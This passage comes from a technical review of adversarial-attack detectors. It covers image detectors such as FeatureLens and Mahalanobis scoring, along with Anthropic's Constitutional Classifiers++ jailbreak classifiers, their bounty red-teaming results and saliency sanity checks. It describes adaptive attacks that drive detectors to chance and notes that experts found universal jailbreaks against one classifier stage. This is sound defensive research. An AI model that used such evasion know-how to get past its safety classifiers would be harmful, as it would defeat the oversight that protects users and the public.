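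In a larger test, *SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) computed the Fourier magnitudes of CIFAR-10 images, one for each of the 3,072 input values, and trained a separate linear classifier on them for each attack. The AUROC was 0.997 for FGSM and 0.979 for PGD, but only 0.561 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.609 for DeepFool, which searches for the nearest point at which the image classifier's answer changes. Harder and colleagues attribute the low figures to both attacks minimising their changes to the image. To detect these attacks, they had to apply the Fourier transform to the image classifier's activations, which made their detector dependent on the network and much harder to interpret.

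Earlier work found that adversarial examples aren't confined to high frequencies. Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026) describes a method that shapes the perturbation to match the original image's spectrum, and reports that the attacks remain highly effective. The high-frequency signature therefore seems to be a property of particular attacks that attackers can avoid.

### The 51 features of FeatureLens

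FeatureLens, published in December 2025, combines many such measurements. It computes 51 numbers from an image and gives them to a small classifier. It needs no access to the model under attack, so one detector can protect different classifiers, including those whose internals are secret.

Nine features describe the frequency spectrum. They include high-frequency energy, the share of energy at middle frequencies, and the entropy of the spectrum, which is high when the energy is spread over many frequencies.

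Another 39 features describe gradients, meaning changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, not gradients of a model's loss. FeatureLens uses Sobel filters, a standard way to find edges, to estimate how fast brightness changes horizontally and vertically at each pixel. These two rates give the strength and direction of any edge at that pixel. Three features are the mean, standard deviation and entropy of the strengths. The other 36 form a histogram of the directions.

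The usual formula for the entropy is

H = −Σ p_b log₂ p_b,

where p_b is the share of pixels whose edge strength falls in bin b. If every pixel has the same edge strength, H = 0. Noise on a plain background typically produces many different strengths and raises H.

A designer might want both entropy and high-frequency energy because some patterns change only one of them, as the four-pixel row shows. If the attacker adds +2, −2, +2, −2, the three differences between neighbours all have size 4, so H stays at 0 while R rises. If the attacker adds +2, −2, −2, +2 instead, the differences have sizes 4, 0 and 4, and H rises to 0.92. But the coefficient of the fastest wave is then 102 − 98 + 98 − 102 = 0, so R doesn't change if only that wave counts as high-frequency.

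Two more features are edge density, which measures how much of the image consists of edges, and texture, which is the average response of Gabor filters. These filters detect stripes of a particular width and direction.

The last feature measures how unusual the whole image is. It relies on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of data by how similar their members are. When one of the sets is a single image z and the other is a reference set of n clean images r₁ to rₙ, the usual squared form is

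k(z,z) − (2/n) Σ k(z,rᵢ) + (1/n²) Σ k(rᵢ,rⱼ),

where k measures the similarity of two images' features. With a Gaussian k, the first term is always 1 and the last depends only on the reference set, so the score rises exactly when the image's average similarity to the reference images falls. This feature has a name, but a high value doesn't reveal in what way the image is unusual. A clean photograph of something the reference set lacks would also get a high value.

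FeatureLens standardises each feature by its mean and spread, then passes all 51 to one of three classifiers. The first is a support vector machine (SVM), which compares the image with selected training examples. The second is a neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and about 5,400 weights in total. The third is XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of 100 decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. All three are far smaller than typical deep detectors, but a person still couldn't follow the whole decision rule of any of them. FeatureLens's claim to be interpretable therefore rests on its named inputs and on the attributions its designers computed afterwards.

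### Results on known and unfamiliar attacks

The designers first tested each version on the same attack it was trained on. They used FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner (C&W) and DAmageNet, a ready-made set of adversarial images based on ImageNet. For each attack, they used 3,000 attacked and 3,000 clean images. They compared FeatureLens with two detectors that examine the classifier under attack. Attack as Detection estimates how large a change to each input is needed to mislead the classifier. HSGL, short for Hamming Similarity with Graph Laplacian, records which of the classifier's units are active and groups inputs with similar patterns. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

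| Detector | FGSM | PGD | C&W | DAmageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureLens with SVM | 97.80 | 98.10 | 98.40 | 98.16 |
| FeatureLens with neural network | 99.60 | 99.40 | 99.50 | 99.62 |
| FeatureLens with XGBoost | 99.75 | 99.85 | 99.70 | 99.50 |
| Attack as Detection | 91.75 | 90.10 | 89.98 | 91.13 |
| HSGL | 98.73 | 98.92 | 98.42 | 98.12 |

FeatureLens with XGBoost beat both baselines, HSGL and Attack as Detection, on every attack, though HSGL was slightly better than the SVM version on three of the four. On DAmageNet, HSGL lost less than a percentage point and Attack as Detection did better than on PGD or C&W. The FeatureLens paper's own figures therefore don't support its claim that both baselines degrade significantly on DAmageNet.

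The differences near the top of the table amount to very few images. The designers describe the split once as 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and once as even, so each test set held either 1,200 or 2,000 images. An accuracy of 99.85% means two or three errors. Half of the test images were clean, and even a detector that raised no false alarms on 1,000 clean images could still raise them on about 0.3% of clean images in general. At that rate, if one input in 10,000 were an attack, most alarms would be false.

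The next experiment trained FeatureLens on one attack and tested it on others. This test is harder and more useful, because a deployed detector will encounter attacks its designers never saw. FeatureLens's accuracy ranged from 86.2% to 99.6%, while the two baselines averaged only about 83% to 86%. On familiar attacks, one baseline had been close to FeatureLens and the other about eight points behind, so the advantage of FeatureLens over HSGL was much clearer on unfamiliar attacks.

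The neural network version trained on C&W and tested on DAmageNet had the lowest accuracy, 86.2%, but its AUROC was 0.992. An AUROC that high guarantees that some threshold would have classified at least 93% of these images correctly. The features still ranked attacks above clean images, but the threshold learned on C&W was wrong for DAmageNet. If nearly all the errors were missed attacks, the detector missed more than a quarter of the attacks. A user could correct the threshold, but only after noticing the new attack and collecting examples of it.

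The FeatureLens paper calls XGBoost the best version overall. XGBoost had the highest average AUROC on unfamiliar attacks, but the SVM had the highest average accuracy on them, about 97% against XGBoost's 95%, despite doing worst on familiar attacks. This may be because XGBoost had fitted its thresholds more closely to the attack in its training set.

The description of these tests is inconsistent in two places. The designers write that they reserved DAmageNet for testing, yet their tables report results for detectors trained on it, and their combined training set includes all four attacks. They also count 16 settings in which the training and test attacks differ, but four attacks allow only 12 such pairs. The other four settings use a mixed test set that includes the training attack, and the published averages include these four settings.

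The most surprising result is on C&W, where an SVM trained only on PGD classified 98% of the test images correctly. A detector that Harder and colleagues trained on C&W itself reached only 54.7%, little better than guessing. The 51 features may capture something that Fourier magnitudes alone do not, and fine statistics are easier to measure on large images than on CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixels. The C&W attack can also make larger changes than necessary if the attacker sets it to produce a confident wrong answer. Another possibility is that the attacked and clean images were resized or saved differently, which would produce high accuracy on every attack, including the faintest. It is impossible to tell from the published figures which of these explanations apply, but resizing and saving the clean images in exactly the same way as the attacked ones would test the last.

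A final experiment tested FeatureLens on visual jailbreaks, in which the attacker perturbs an image given to a model that reads both images and text. Accuracy was 86.8% when the perturbation was limited to 16/255, 92.4% at 32/255, 94.8% at 64/255 and 98.2% with no limit. Each accuracy was measured on about 200 images. Larger perturbations were easier to detect, as expected of a detector that measures pixel statistics. For the same reason, FeatureLens has little to measure when a jailbreak relies on the wording of the prompt and leaves the image unaltered.

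None of these experiments includes an adaptive attack. Testing on an unfamiliar attack shows how the detector handles a change of method, but the four attacks in the main tests did not take the 51 features into account. An attacker who knows the formulas for those features could use them to try to evade the detector.

### The two theorems

FeatureLens's designers also offer a mathematical argument that attacks must be visible in their features. Let φ(x) be the list of features of a clean image x, and let x′ be the image after any perturbation with an L2 size of at most ε. Their first theorem states that

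‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖² ≥ δ₁² + δ₂²,

where δ₁ is the change in high-frequency energy and δ₂ is the change in gradient entropy.

This inequality is true, but it follows from the definition of distance. The left side sums the squared changes in all the features, and the right side sums only two of them, so the left side can't be smaller. To show that attacks detectably change the features, the theorem would need a positive lower limit on δ₁ or δ₂, and it gives none. When an attacker adds 2 to every pixel of the flat row, the high-frequency energy and the gradient entropy both stay at 0, so the theorem guarantees only that the features move by at least 0. The proof also doesn't use the fact that an attack has to fool the classifier, so it applies equally to harmless changes and to no change at all.

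The second theorem assumes that the features do move, by at least some distance Δ that exceeds the variation within a class. It concludes that a linear classifier exists which gives x and x′ opposite signs. The proof constructs one by setting

w = φ(x′) − φ(x) and b = −w·φ(x) − ½‖w‖².

Substituting these into the score w·φ + b gives −½‖w‖² for the clean image and +½‖w‖² for the attacked one, so the boundary lies halfway between the two. This works for any two images with different features, whether or not either is an attack.

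A useful detector needs a single boundary with all the clean images on one side and all the attacks on the other. The theorem doesn't guarantee one, even when its assumption holds. Suppose there are only two features, and three clean images lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. An attack moves each image a distance of about 1.15, through the centre of the triangle to the point equally far on the other side. Each move is longer than the distance between any two clean images or any two attacked images. A line can separate each clean image from its own attacked copy. But the clean and attacked triangles overlap to form a six-pointed star, so no line separates all the clean images from all the attacked ones.

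The high accuracy in the experiments shows that the classifiers could separate the attacked and clean images in the test sets. This is an empirical finding about those attacks, and it gives no reason to expect that the classifiers could also detect untried attacks. It also doesn't show that a linear boundary would have been enough, because the SVM uses a Gaussian kernel and the neural network and XGBoost are non-linear too.

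### What the feature-importance analysis explains

To support their claim that the detector is transparent and auditable, the designers examined which features XGBoost relied on. They used three standard measures: gain (how much the splits on a feature reduce the training error), cover (how many samples those splits affect) and weight (how often the trees use the feature). They also computed SHAP attributions for individual images. The features ranked near the top included the share of energy at middle frequencies, the entropy of the spectrum, the entropy of the gradients and one bin of the direction histogram, GradHist_20. The designers report that frequency and gradient features also dominated in the SVM and the neural network.

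They treat this agreement as evidence that the detector's reasons are stable, but it is better evidence about the data. All three classifiers learned from the same images, so if the attacked images differed from the clean ones in some accidental way, all three would probably use that difference, and their attributions would agree just as well. For example, the MNIST border would have ranked first in any such analysis of Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector.

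GradHist_20 may help detection only by accident. It counts edges in a narrow range of directions, about 10 degrees wide if the 36 bins cover a full circle, and there is no obvious reason why FGSM or PGD would add edges in one particular direction. Its usefulness may come from how the filters respond to pixel noise, how the images were prepared, or chance among 36 similar bins.

The prominence of middle frequencies is easier to justify, because earlier studies found that standard attacks such as C&W mostly change that part of the spectrum. But it fits poorly with the first theorem, which is about high-frequency energy, a feature the designers don't name among their leading examples.

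They then removed the 14 features that contributed least and retrained on the remaining 37. Performance fell by about 5%. They present this as a sign that the selected features are robust, and for some uses a smaller detector may be worth the loss. But a fall in accuracy from 99% to 94%, for example, would mean six times as many errors. Features that look unimportant individually evidently matter in combination, so an analyst who reads only the top few attributions for an alarm can miss much of what the detector uses.

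Even a complete set of attributions would leave much unexplained. Suppose FeatureLens flags a photograph and SHAP attributes most of the score to the middle-frequency share. The analyst learns that this share is unusual compared with the average image, but not where the suspicious pixels are, because the feature summarises the whole picture. A scanner, a cheap camera or heavy compression might also have changed the share, and the explanation would look the same. The main experiments include no clean images with ordinary noise, blur or compression, so they don't show how often this would happen.

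A similar detector shows how researchers can use attributions alongside other evidence. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen, 2026) studies attacks hidden in the weights of super-resolution models, which enlarge images and fill in detail. The tampered models produce pictures that look right to people but make a classifier mistake, for example, war planes for trailer trucks. The detector divides each picture's spectrum into 256 bands from low to high frequency, measures the average power in each, and passes the results to XGBoost.

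When Reid and colleagues trained and tested the detector on the same super-resolution model, its AUROC was 0.926 for SRCNN and 0.997 for EDSR and SwinIR. When they trained it on EDSR and SwinIR and tested it on SRCNN, it classified every attacked SRCNN picture as clean.

The Shapley values suggested why. For EDSR and SwinIR, the highest-frequency bands had by far the most influence, and a plot of the spectra showed that the attacks had sharply increased the power there. In SRCNN's attacked pictures, the power at most of those frequencies was slightly lower than in the clean ones. A detector that had learned to look for extra high-frequency power would not flag them on that basis, just as the rule in the fence example gave the attacked row a lower suspicion score than the clean one. Adding SRCNN's pictures to the training set raised the AUROC on them to 0.934.

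The attributions were useful here because each input was the power in one band, which Reid and colleagues could compare directly in clean and attacked pictures. Someone who had seen the attributions for EDSR and SwinIR could have predicted that the detector would miss an attack that added no high-frequency power. But the attributions couldn't show that such an attack existed, and only a test on SRCNN revealed one. The same approach could clarify what GradHist_20 contributes to FeatureLens. Researchers could plot its values for attacked images, clean images, and clean images resized and saved in the same way as the attacked ones. If the values for the last group resembled those for the attacked images, the bin would be measuring the effects of resizing and saving.

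## Deep detectors and what can be read from them

A deep detector learns from examples what marks attacks leave, so its designers don't have to guess them in advance. But because it works on raw pixels or activations instead of named measurements, a person can interpret much less of what it does. How much they can interpret depends on the detector's design and partly on its training.

### Early detectors that read activations

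Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and froze its weights. They then made an adversarial copy of every training image and trained a small second network, the detector, to tell the copies from the originals. The detector took the activations at one of the classifier's layers as input and output the probability that the image was adversarial.

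On test sets where half the images were attacked, the detector was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%. Detectors trained on an attack with many small steps also caught the weaker FGSM, but the reverse didn't hold.

On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a detector trained on a faint version of one attack did no better than chance, but a detector trained on a stronger version of the same attack reached 78% accuracy on the faint one. The faint attack therefore left detectable marks that the first detector hadn't learned to recognise. A designer who saw only the first result could easily have concluded that the attack left no such marks.

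Metzen and colleagues also attacked their own detector. Their adaptive attack maximises

(1 − σ)·J_cls + σ·J_det,

where J_cls is the classifier's loss, J_det is the detector's loss on the attacked image, and σ sets the balance between them. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, and no pixel changed by more than one brightness step, detection fell close to chance while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. Training the detector on fresh attacks of this kind brought detection back above 70% for every σ, though only against the attack it had trained on.

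This detector gives an analyst a single probability and no explanation for it. Metzen and colleagues suggested that inspecting the detector's network might help explain adversarial examples, but left that to future work.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used a formula in place of the second network. They computed the average activations μ_c for each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how much the activations vary around those averages and how they vary together. The score of an image x with activations f(x) is

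M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image is from a class relative to the normal variation. A low M means the image is far from every class.

Suppose a layer has two activations that vary independently, the first with a variance of 4 and the second with a variance of 0.01. One image differs from the average dog by 4 in the first activation and 0.1 in the second, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 16/4 + 0.01/0.01 = 5. Another differs by 2 and 0.5, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 4/4 + 0.25/0.01 = 26. The second image is closer to the average dog in ordinary distance, but it is more suspicious because the second activation rarely varies that much.

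Lee and colleagues computed M at several layers and took a weighted sum of the results, with weights learned from labelled attacks. In static tests on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC was 0.999 for FGSM, 0.958 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.916 for DeepFool. When they learned the weights from FGSM alone, the AUROC fell slightly for Carlini–Wagner, to 0.939, and much more for DeepFool, to 0.781.

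This detector is easier to interpret than a second network because an analyst can see which class the image came closest to at each layer and how much each layer added to the score. The score can't be explained further, because the activations don't correspond to named concepts.

Dividing by small variances can also produce extreme scores from tiny changes, as it did with the borders of MNIST digits in Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which applies Mahalanobis distance to language-model prompts, estimates the covariance using shrinkage, a method that makes such extremes less likely. Because its reference set contains both harmless and plainly harmful prompts, an alarm indicates that a prompt produced unusual activations and does not show that the request was harmful.

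### Image detectors of 2025 and 2026

Later detectors often keep a deep network but simplify the decision at the end. *KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) fine-tunes an image encoder on clean images and then classifies each image twice, using two similarity measures. One measure is sensitive to faint changes spread over many values and the other to large changes in a few. The detector flags the image if the two predictions differ. The rule is easy to follow, and an analyst can see which two labels conflicted. But the analyst can't see which label is right or what in the picture caused the disagreement, because the encoder is as opaque as any other deep network. Li and Shoukry prove that the method works under certain conditions, so a user also needs to know whether they hold.

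*Learning to Verify* (2026) describes a separate network, the verifier, that estimates the probability of the class the classifier chose. The system rejects the image if this probability falls below a threshold set for that class. Again, a rejection clearly means that the verifier gave the classifier's label a low probability, but it doesn't show why.

Researchers can learn something about what a detector responds to by testing it on attacks it wasn't trained on. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector trained only on PGD still worked well on four other attacks, and concludes that it didn't rely only on features specific to PGD. The detector may still rely on something that all five attacks share and that a new attack could avoid.

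Some recent designers also test their detectors against informed attackers. The attack in *USAD* (2026) maximises the classifier's loss minus the detector's statistic, which is essentially the attack Metzen and colleagues used. *GraphRectify* (2026), which is about moving a detector from one classifier to another, also ends with attacks on both the classifier and the detector. *Learning to Verify* recommends attacking every detector directly, checking that the changes stay within the budget, and reporting how often the attack succeeds.

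Mizrahi and colleagues designed U-CAN, a detector that attaches small networks to several layers of a frozen classifier. They train these networks only on clean images, to draw images of the same class together and push different classes apart, so that attacked images stand out. U-CAN's average F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, fell from 90.1% on static attacks to 70.0% on an adaptive one. If half the test images are attacks, a detector that flags everything scores 66.7%. On one dataset, U-CAN scored 66.6% with all three classifiers tested.

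### Constitutional Classifiers++

The best-documented deep detector in commercial use guards Anthropic's Claude models against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built it in stages and tested each stage by paying people to try to break it.

Constitutional classifiers are named after a constitution, a written set of rules about what the guarded model may help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Language models write examples that obey or break the rules, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples. An early version of the training data contained about 70,000 prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons and half harmless.

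The older system had one classifier for prompts and another that read the model's answers without the prompts. An answer that looks harmless alone can look harmful when read with its prompt, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an exchange classifier. It first reads the prompt, then rereads the prompt and the answer so far as the model writes, and can stop the answer at any point. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older system.

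The next design, a cascade, saves computing. A small classifier screens every exchange, and a larger one checks only the roughly 10% that the small one flags. If checking an exchange takes 1 unit of compute in the first stage and 3 in the second, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units instead of 3. The first stage can raise many false alarms because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal. However, the larger classifier never checks an attack that the small one misses.

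### The probe and its smoothing

The final system uses a linear probe as its first stage. At each token t (a word or piece of a word), the probe computes

p_t = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b),

where ψ_t contains the guarded model's activations from all its layers at that token, W and b are learned, and σ turns the result into a probability. The value inside the brackets is called the logit, and a logit above 0 means a probability above one half.

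Single tokens can give misleading spikes, so during training the probe averages its logits over the last M tokens:

z̄_t = (1/M) Σ (Wᵀψ_{t−k} + b), for k from 0 to M − 1.

Cunningham and colleagues found that M = 16 worked best. Suppose one token has a logit of 8 and the other fifteen have −2. The average is (8 − 30)/16, or about −1.4, so the spike doesn't count as harmful. If four tokens have a logit of 8 and the other twelve have −2, the average rises to 0.5. In use, the system replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

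Each training label covers a whole exchange, but harmful exchanges often begin harmlessly, so an ordinary loss would penalise the probe for giving the harmless opening a low score. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's loss in proportion to exp(z̄_t/τ), where z̄_t is the smoothed logit at that token and τ is a constant that they set to 1. If a harmful exchange has a smoothed logit of −4 at one token and 2 at another, the first token gets about 0.25% of their combined weight. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on any token that the probe confidently scores as harmful. The weighting makes the scores more accurate and easier to read, because the probe can keep them low until something harmful appears.

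*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compared ways of combining token-level evidence. Probes that averaged over a whole prompt did badly on long ones, because a short harmful passage barely changed the average. Suppose ten consecutive tokens in a prompt of 1,000 score 1 and the rest score 0. The plain average is 0.01, but a moving average that gives half its weight to the newest token peaks at 0.999. The study's moving-average probe, which used the peak as its score, outperformed a separate classifier about 2% of the guarded model's size and required almost no extra computation. Retraining only the model's last layer also gave good results. But the attacks in these tests had targeted other systems, and the researchers warned that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because a probe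 sits inside the model being attacked.

In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system adds the two logits:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

The probe and the classifier together outperformed either one alone on recorded jailbreaks. The two also ranked those jailbreaks less similarly than two separate classifiers did, so each presumably picks up something the other misses, though nobody has shown what.

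### Red-teaming results

Red-teamers received access to the guarded model and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They had to find one method that would get detailed answers to all eight, and the top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000. Language models graded each answer against key points drawn from an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five questions.

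| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the older system's rate. This is good evidence that they are harder to break, although the guarded models also differed between tests. Starting with the cascade test, the organisers also replaced four of the eight questions and increased the rewards for attacks that worked on all eight.

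The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the newer systems. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so a system no better than the cascade would have about an even chance of showing one or none. The final system's clearest advantage is that it uses about one-eighth as much compute as the cascade.

Four attacks got the older system to answer all eight questions in sufficient detail. One attack did the same to the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. The bounty programme found no such attack on the cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues write in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme also found no universal attack on the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. This result is weaker evidence than it would seem from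 the number of hours, because the cascade passed the same kind of test and experts still found universal jailbreaks for it.

The 0.05% comes from running the system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the refused queries may have been real attacks, so 0.05% is probably a slight overestimate of the false alarm rate. It also doesn't measure how many attacks went undetected.

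### The constitution, the token scores and the weights

A reviewer can read the whole constitution and find a rule that is missing, too broad or ambiguous, which is an advantage over a detector trained on an unexplained collection of attacks. But the constitution describes what the designers wanted, and the classifiers learned from examples that a language model wrote to fit it. The experimental probe that Cunningham and colleagues analysed in detail was one step further removed from the constitution, because it learned from another trained classifier's scores for those examples. A reviewer who finds a sensible rule still has to test whether the detector follows it.

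The score at each token shows when the detector began to respond. If the score stays low for 300 tokens and then climbs, the reviewer knows where to start reading. The words at the peak may not have caused the alarm, because the activations at each token depend on all the text before it. The decisive phrase might be in the prompt, hundreds of tokens earlier. Smoothing makes the position even less precise, since the score takes several tokens to rise.

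The probe's weights are the least informative part. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations, for which a probe on every layer would have 188,416 weights, all on unnamed activations. The largest weights needn't mark the most important activations, because activations have different scales, and several that carry the same information can share the weight between them in many ways. Using fewer layers would shorten the list, but it made detection worse. (Some researchers build probes on the features of sparse autoencoders instead, many of which people can name.)

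Anthropic says the probe picks up patterns that reflect something like "this seems harmful", and compares them to gut intuitions. But Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. It may be responding partly to scientific subject matter, which is common in the harmful examples. Researchers could test this by comparing its scores on harmless and harmful requests about the same subjects.

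Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. This conflicts with the earlier warning from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, and with the results on images, where Metzen and colleagues defeated a detector that read activations. Those attackers had access to gradients and Anthropic's red-teamers did not, so both views could be right for different attackers. The red-teaming doesn't settle this, because it tested the probe and the larger classifier together.

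The larger classifier is a fine-tuned language model, and its score comes with no explanation. A reviewer can only compare the two weighted terms in the final sum. If the probe's logit is 4 and the classifier's is −2, the weighted sum is 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3, so the alarm came from the probe.

### Saliency maps and their sanity checks

When a detector's output comes with no explanation, an analyst can compute a saliency map afterwards, for example from the gradient of the detector's score. The map might highlight a caption that appears only in the attacked training images. An analyst can make a similar map over the words of a prompt.

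A saliency map can look right without depending on what the detector learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests for this by replacing a trained model's weights with random ones, all at once, progressively through the layers, or in one layer at a time, and comparing the maps before and after. A random model has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what the trained model learned. For a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights always changes the gradient map.

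In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a model on shuffled labels and checked whether the maps changed. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they found that some methods, including guided backpropagation, were insensitive to both the weights and the training data. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the layers, which gives cleaner pictures than the plain gradient.

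*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) points out that a map resembling the output of an edge detector can look coherent even if it is unrelated to the decision. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) observes that an explanation method could produce a compelling map by always highlighting the middle of the face. Similarly, an analyst who sees a truck's outline in a map explaining a detector's alarm may assume that someone tampered with the truck, even though a detector with random weights would produce the same outline.

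Plain gradients passed both tests, as did integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects these results and warns that they depend on the implementation, architecture and dataset. It lists no results from either test for the two common versions of SHAP.

Later work has made the tests look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the weight test's outcome depends on the images used. The researchers combined several objects in one picture and trained models to label only one of them, so they knew which part of the picture should matter. On these tasks, guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random model. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) reports that, by one measure, maps from a completely random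 network were still slightly better than pure noise, which suggests that a network's architecture shapes its maps before any training. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the weight test only as a supplementary check because the test has known shortcomings.

Even a clear pass shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that it is correct, and for ordinary photographs nobody knows what the correct map would be. The problem is worse for detectors, because an attack such as FGSM changes nearly every pixel, so there may be no particular region for a map to highlight.

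Both kinds of test would be easy to adapt. For a detector that reads a classifier's activations, researchers could randomise the detector's weights but not the classifier's. If the map hardly changed, it would reflect the classifier, and the analyst could learn nothing from it about the alarm. Replacing W with random numbers would apply the same test to a probe on a language model. Researchers could also attack only the left half of each image during training and testing, and check whether the maps of the detector's alarms concentrate on that half.

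## Detectors that use explanations as their signal

Saliency maps can explain a detector's alarm after it is raised, but some detectors take an explanation of the classifier's prediction as input and look for signs of attack in it. An attack that changes the prediction may also disturb the explanation. For example, if a classifier labels an altered image of a truck as a cat, its attributions may not look like those for an ordinary image of a cat.

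Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, give a reason why attributions might reveal an attack. They draw on a theory by Ilyas and colleagues, who distinguish robust features, such as a car's wheels, from non-robust ones, which are patterns people don't notice. Both predict the class well, but a small perturbation can change only the non-robust ones. The classifier's prediction for an attacked image should therefore depend unusually heavily on non-robust features, and attributions might show this.

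### The spread of leave-one-out attributions

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ML-LOO*, used one of the simplest attribution methods. Leave-one-out sets one input value at a time to zero and records how far the probability of the predicted class c falls:

φᵢ(x) = f_c(x) − f_c(x with value i set to 0).

These attributions were more spread out on attacked CIFAR-10 images than on clean ones. Yang and colleagues measured the spread by the interquartile range, which is the attribution three-quarters of the way up the sorted list minus the one a quarter of the way up. Their detector flags an image as suspicious if its range exceeds a threshold.

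They conjecture that attacks push images into unstable regions, where small changes have large effects. Suppose a two-class classifier computes a lead m for the predicted class and converts it to the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and that zeroing a pixel raises or lowers m by up to 0.4. For a clean image with m = 5, the attributions lie between about −0.002 and 0.003. For an attacked image that has barely crossed the boundary, with m = 0.1, they lie between about −0.1 and 0.1, a range more than thirty times as wide.

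In this example, the spread mostly shows how close the image is to the decision boundary. An ambiguous clean image would also have a wide spread, and an attack that made the classifier confident of the wrong answer would have a narrow one. Yang and colleagues found that confident attacks defeated this version of the detector, so they developed a multi-layer version, ML-LOO. It also measures how much each input value affects neurons in the middle layers, and combines the spreads with logistic regression.

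For each attack, they trained ML-LOO on 1,000 attacked images and their clean originals, and tested it on another 1,000 pairs. With a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was between 0.981 and 0.999 for six attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, ML-LOO caught 86% of Carlini–Wagner attacks, against 57% for the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues. With a different classifier, DenseNet, the AUROC for the same attack was still 0.977, but ML-LOO caught only 33% at that rate. (For DenseNet on CIFAR-100, the published figures for three attacks are identical to those for the other three, so at least one set must be a mistake.)

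ML-LOO did less well in harder static tests. Its AUROC was 0.840 when the Carlini–Wagner attack varied in confidence, though this was still above the Mahalanobis detector's 0.640. A version of ML-LOO trained on Carlini–Wagner alone had an AUROC of 0.992 on DeepFool but only 0.796 on FGSM, where it detected 14% of the attack images at a false positive rate of 5%. ML-LOO is also slow because the classifier has to run again for every input value, or 3,072 extra times for one small CIFAR-10 image.

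### SHAP values and gradient maps

Fidel and colleagues trained a detector on SHAP values that measure how much each neuron in the classifier's last hidden layer contributed to the score of each class. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 64 neurons in that layer and ten classes gives 640 values per image, and their MNIST classifier gives 1,280. They call this list of values the image's signature. In one example, they altered an image of a car so that the classifier labelled it a cat, and its signature shared some of its pattern with those of ordinary cars and some with those of ordinary cats.

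Fidel and colleagues then trained a neural network to separate clean signatures from attacked ones. Its AUROC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. When they left each attack out of training and tested the detector on it, the AUROC was 0.965 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on MNIST, so the detector did not depend on having seen the particular attack. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector, and the researchers left adaptive attacks to future work.

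It is unclear how much the explanations contributed to these results. All 640 values in the signature can be computed from the last layer's 64 activations and the classifier's fixed weights, so the signature can't contain any evidence of an attack that the activations lack. It may still present that evidence in a form that is easier to learn from. Training the same detector on the raw activations would show whether it does, but Fidel and colleagues report no such comparison.

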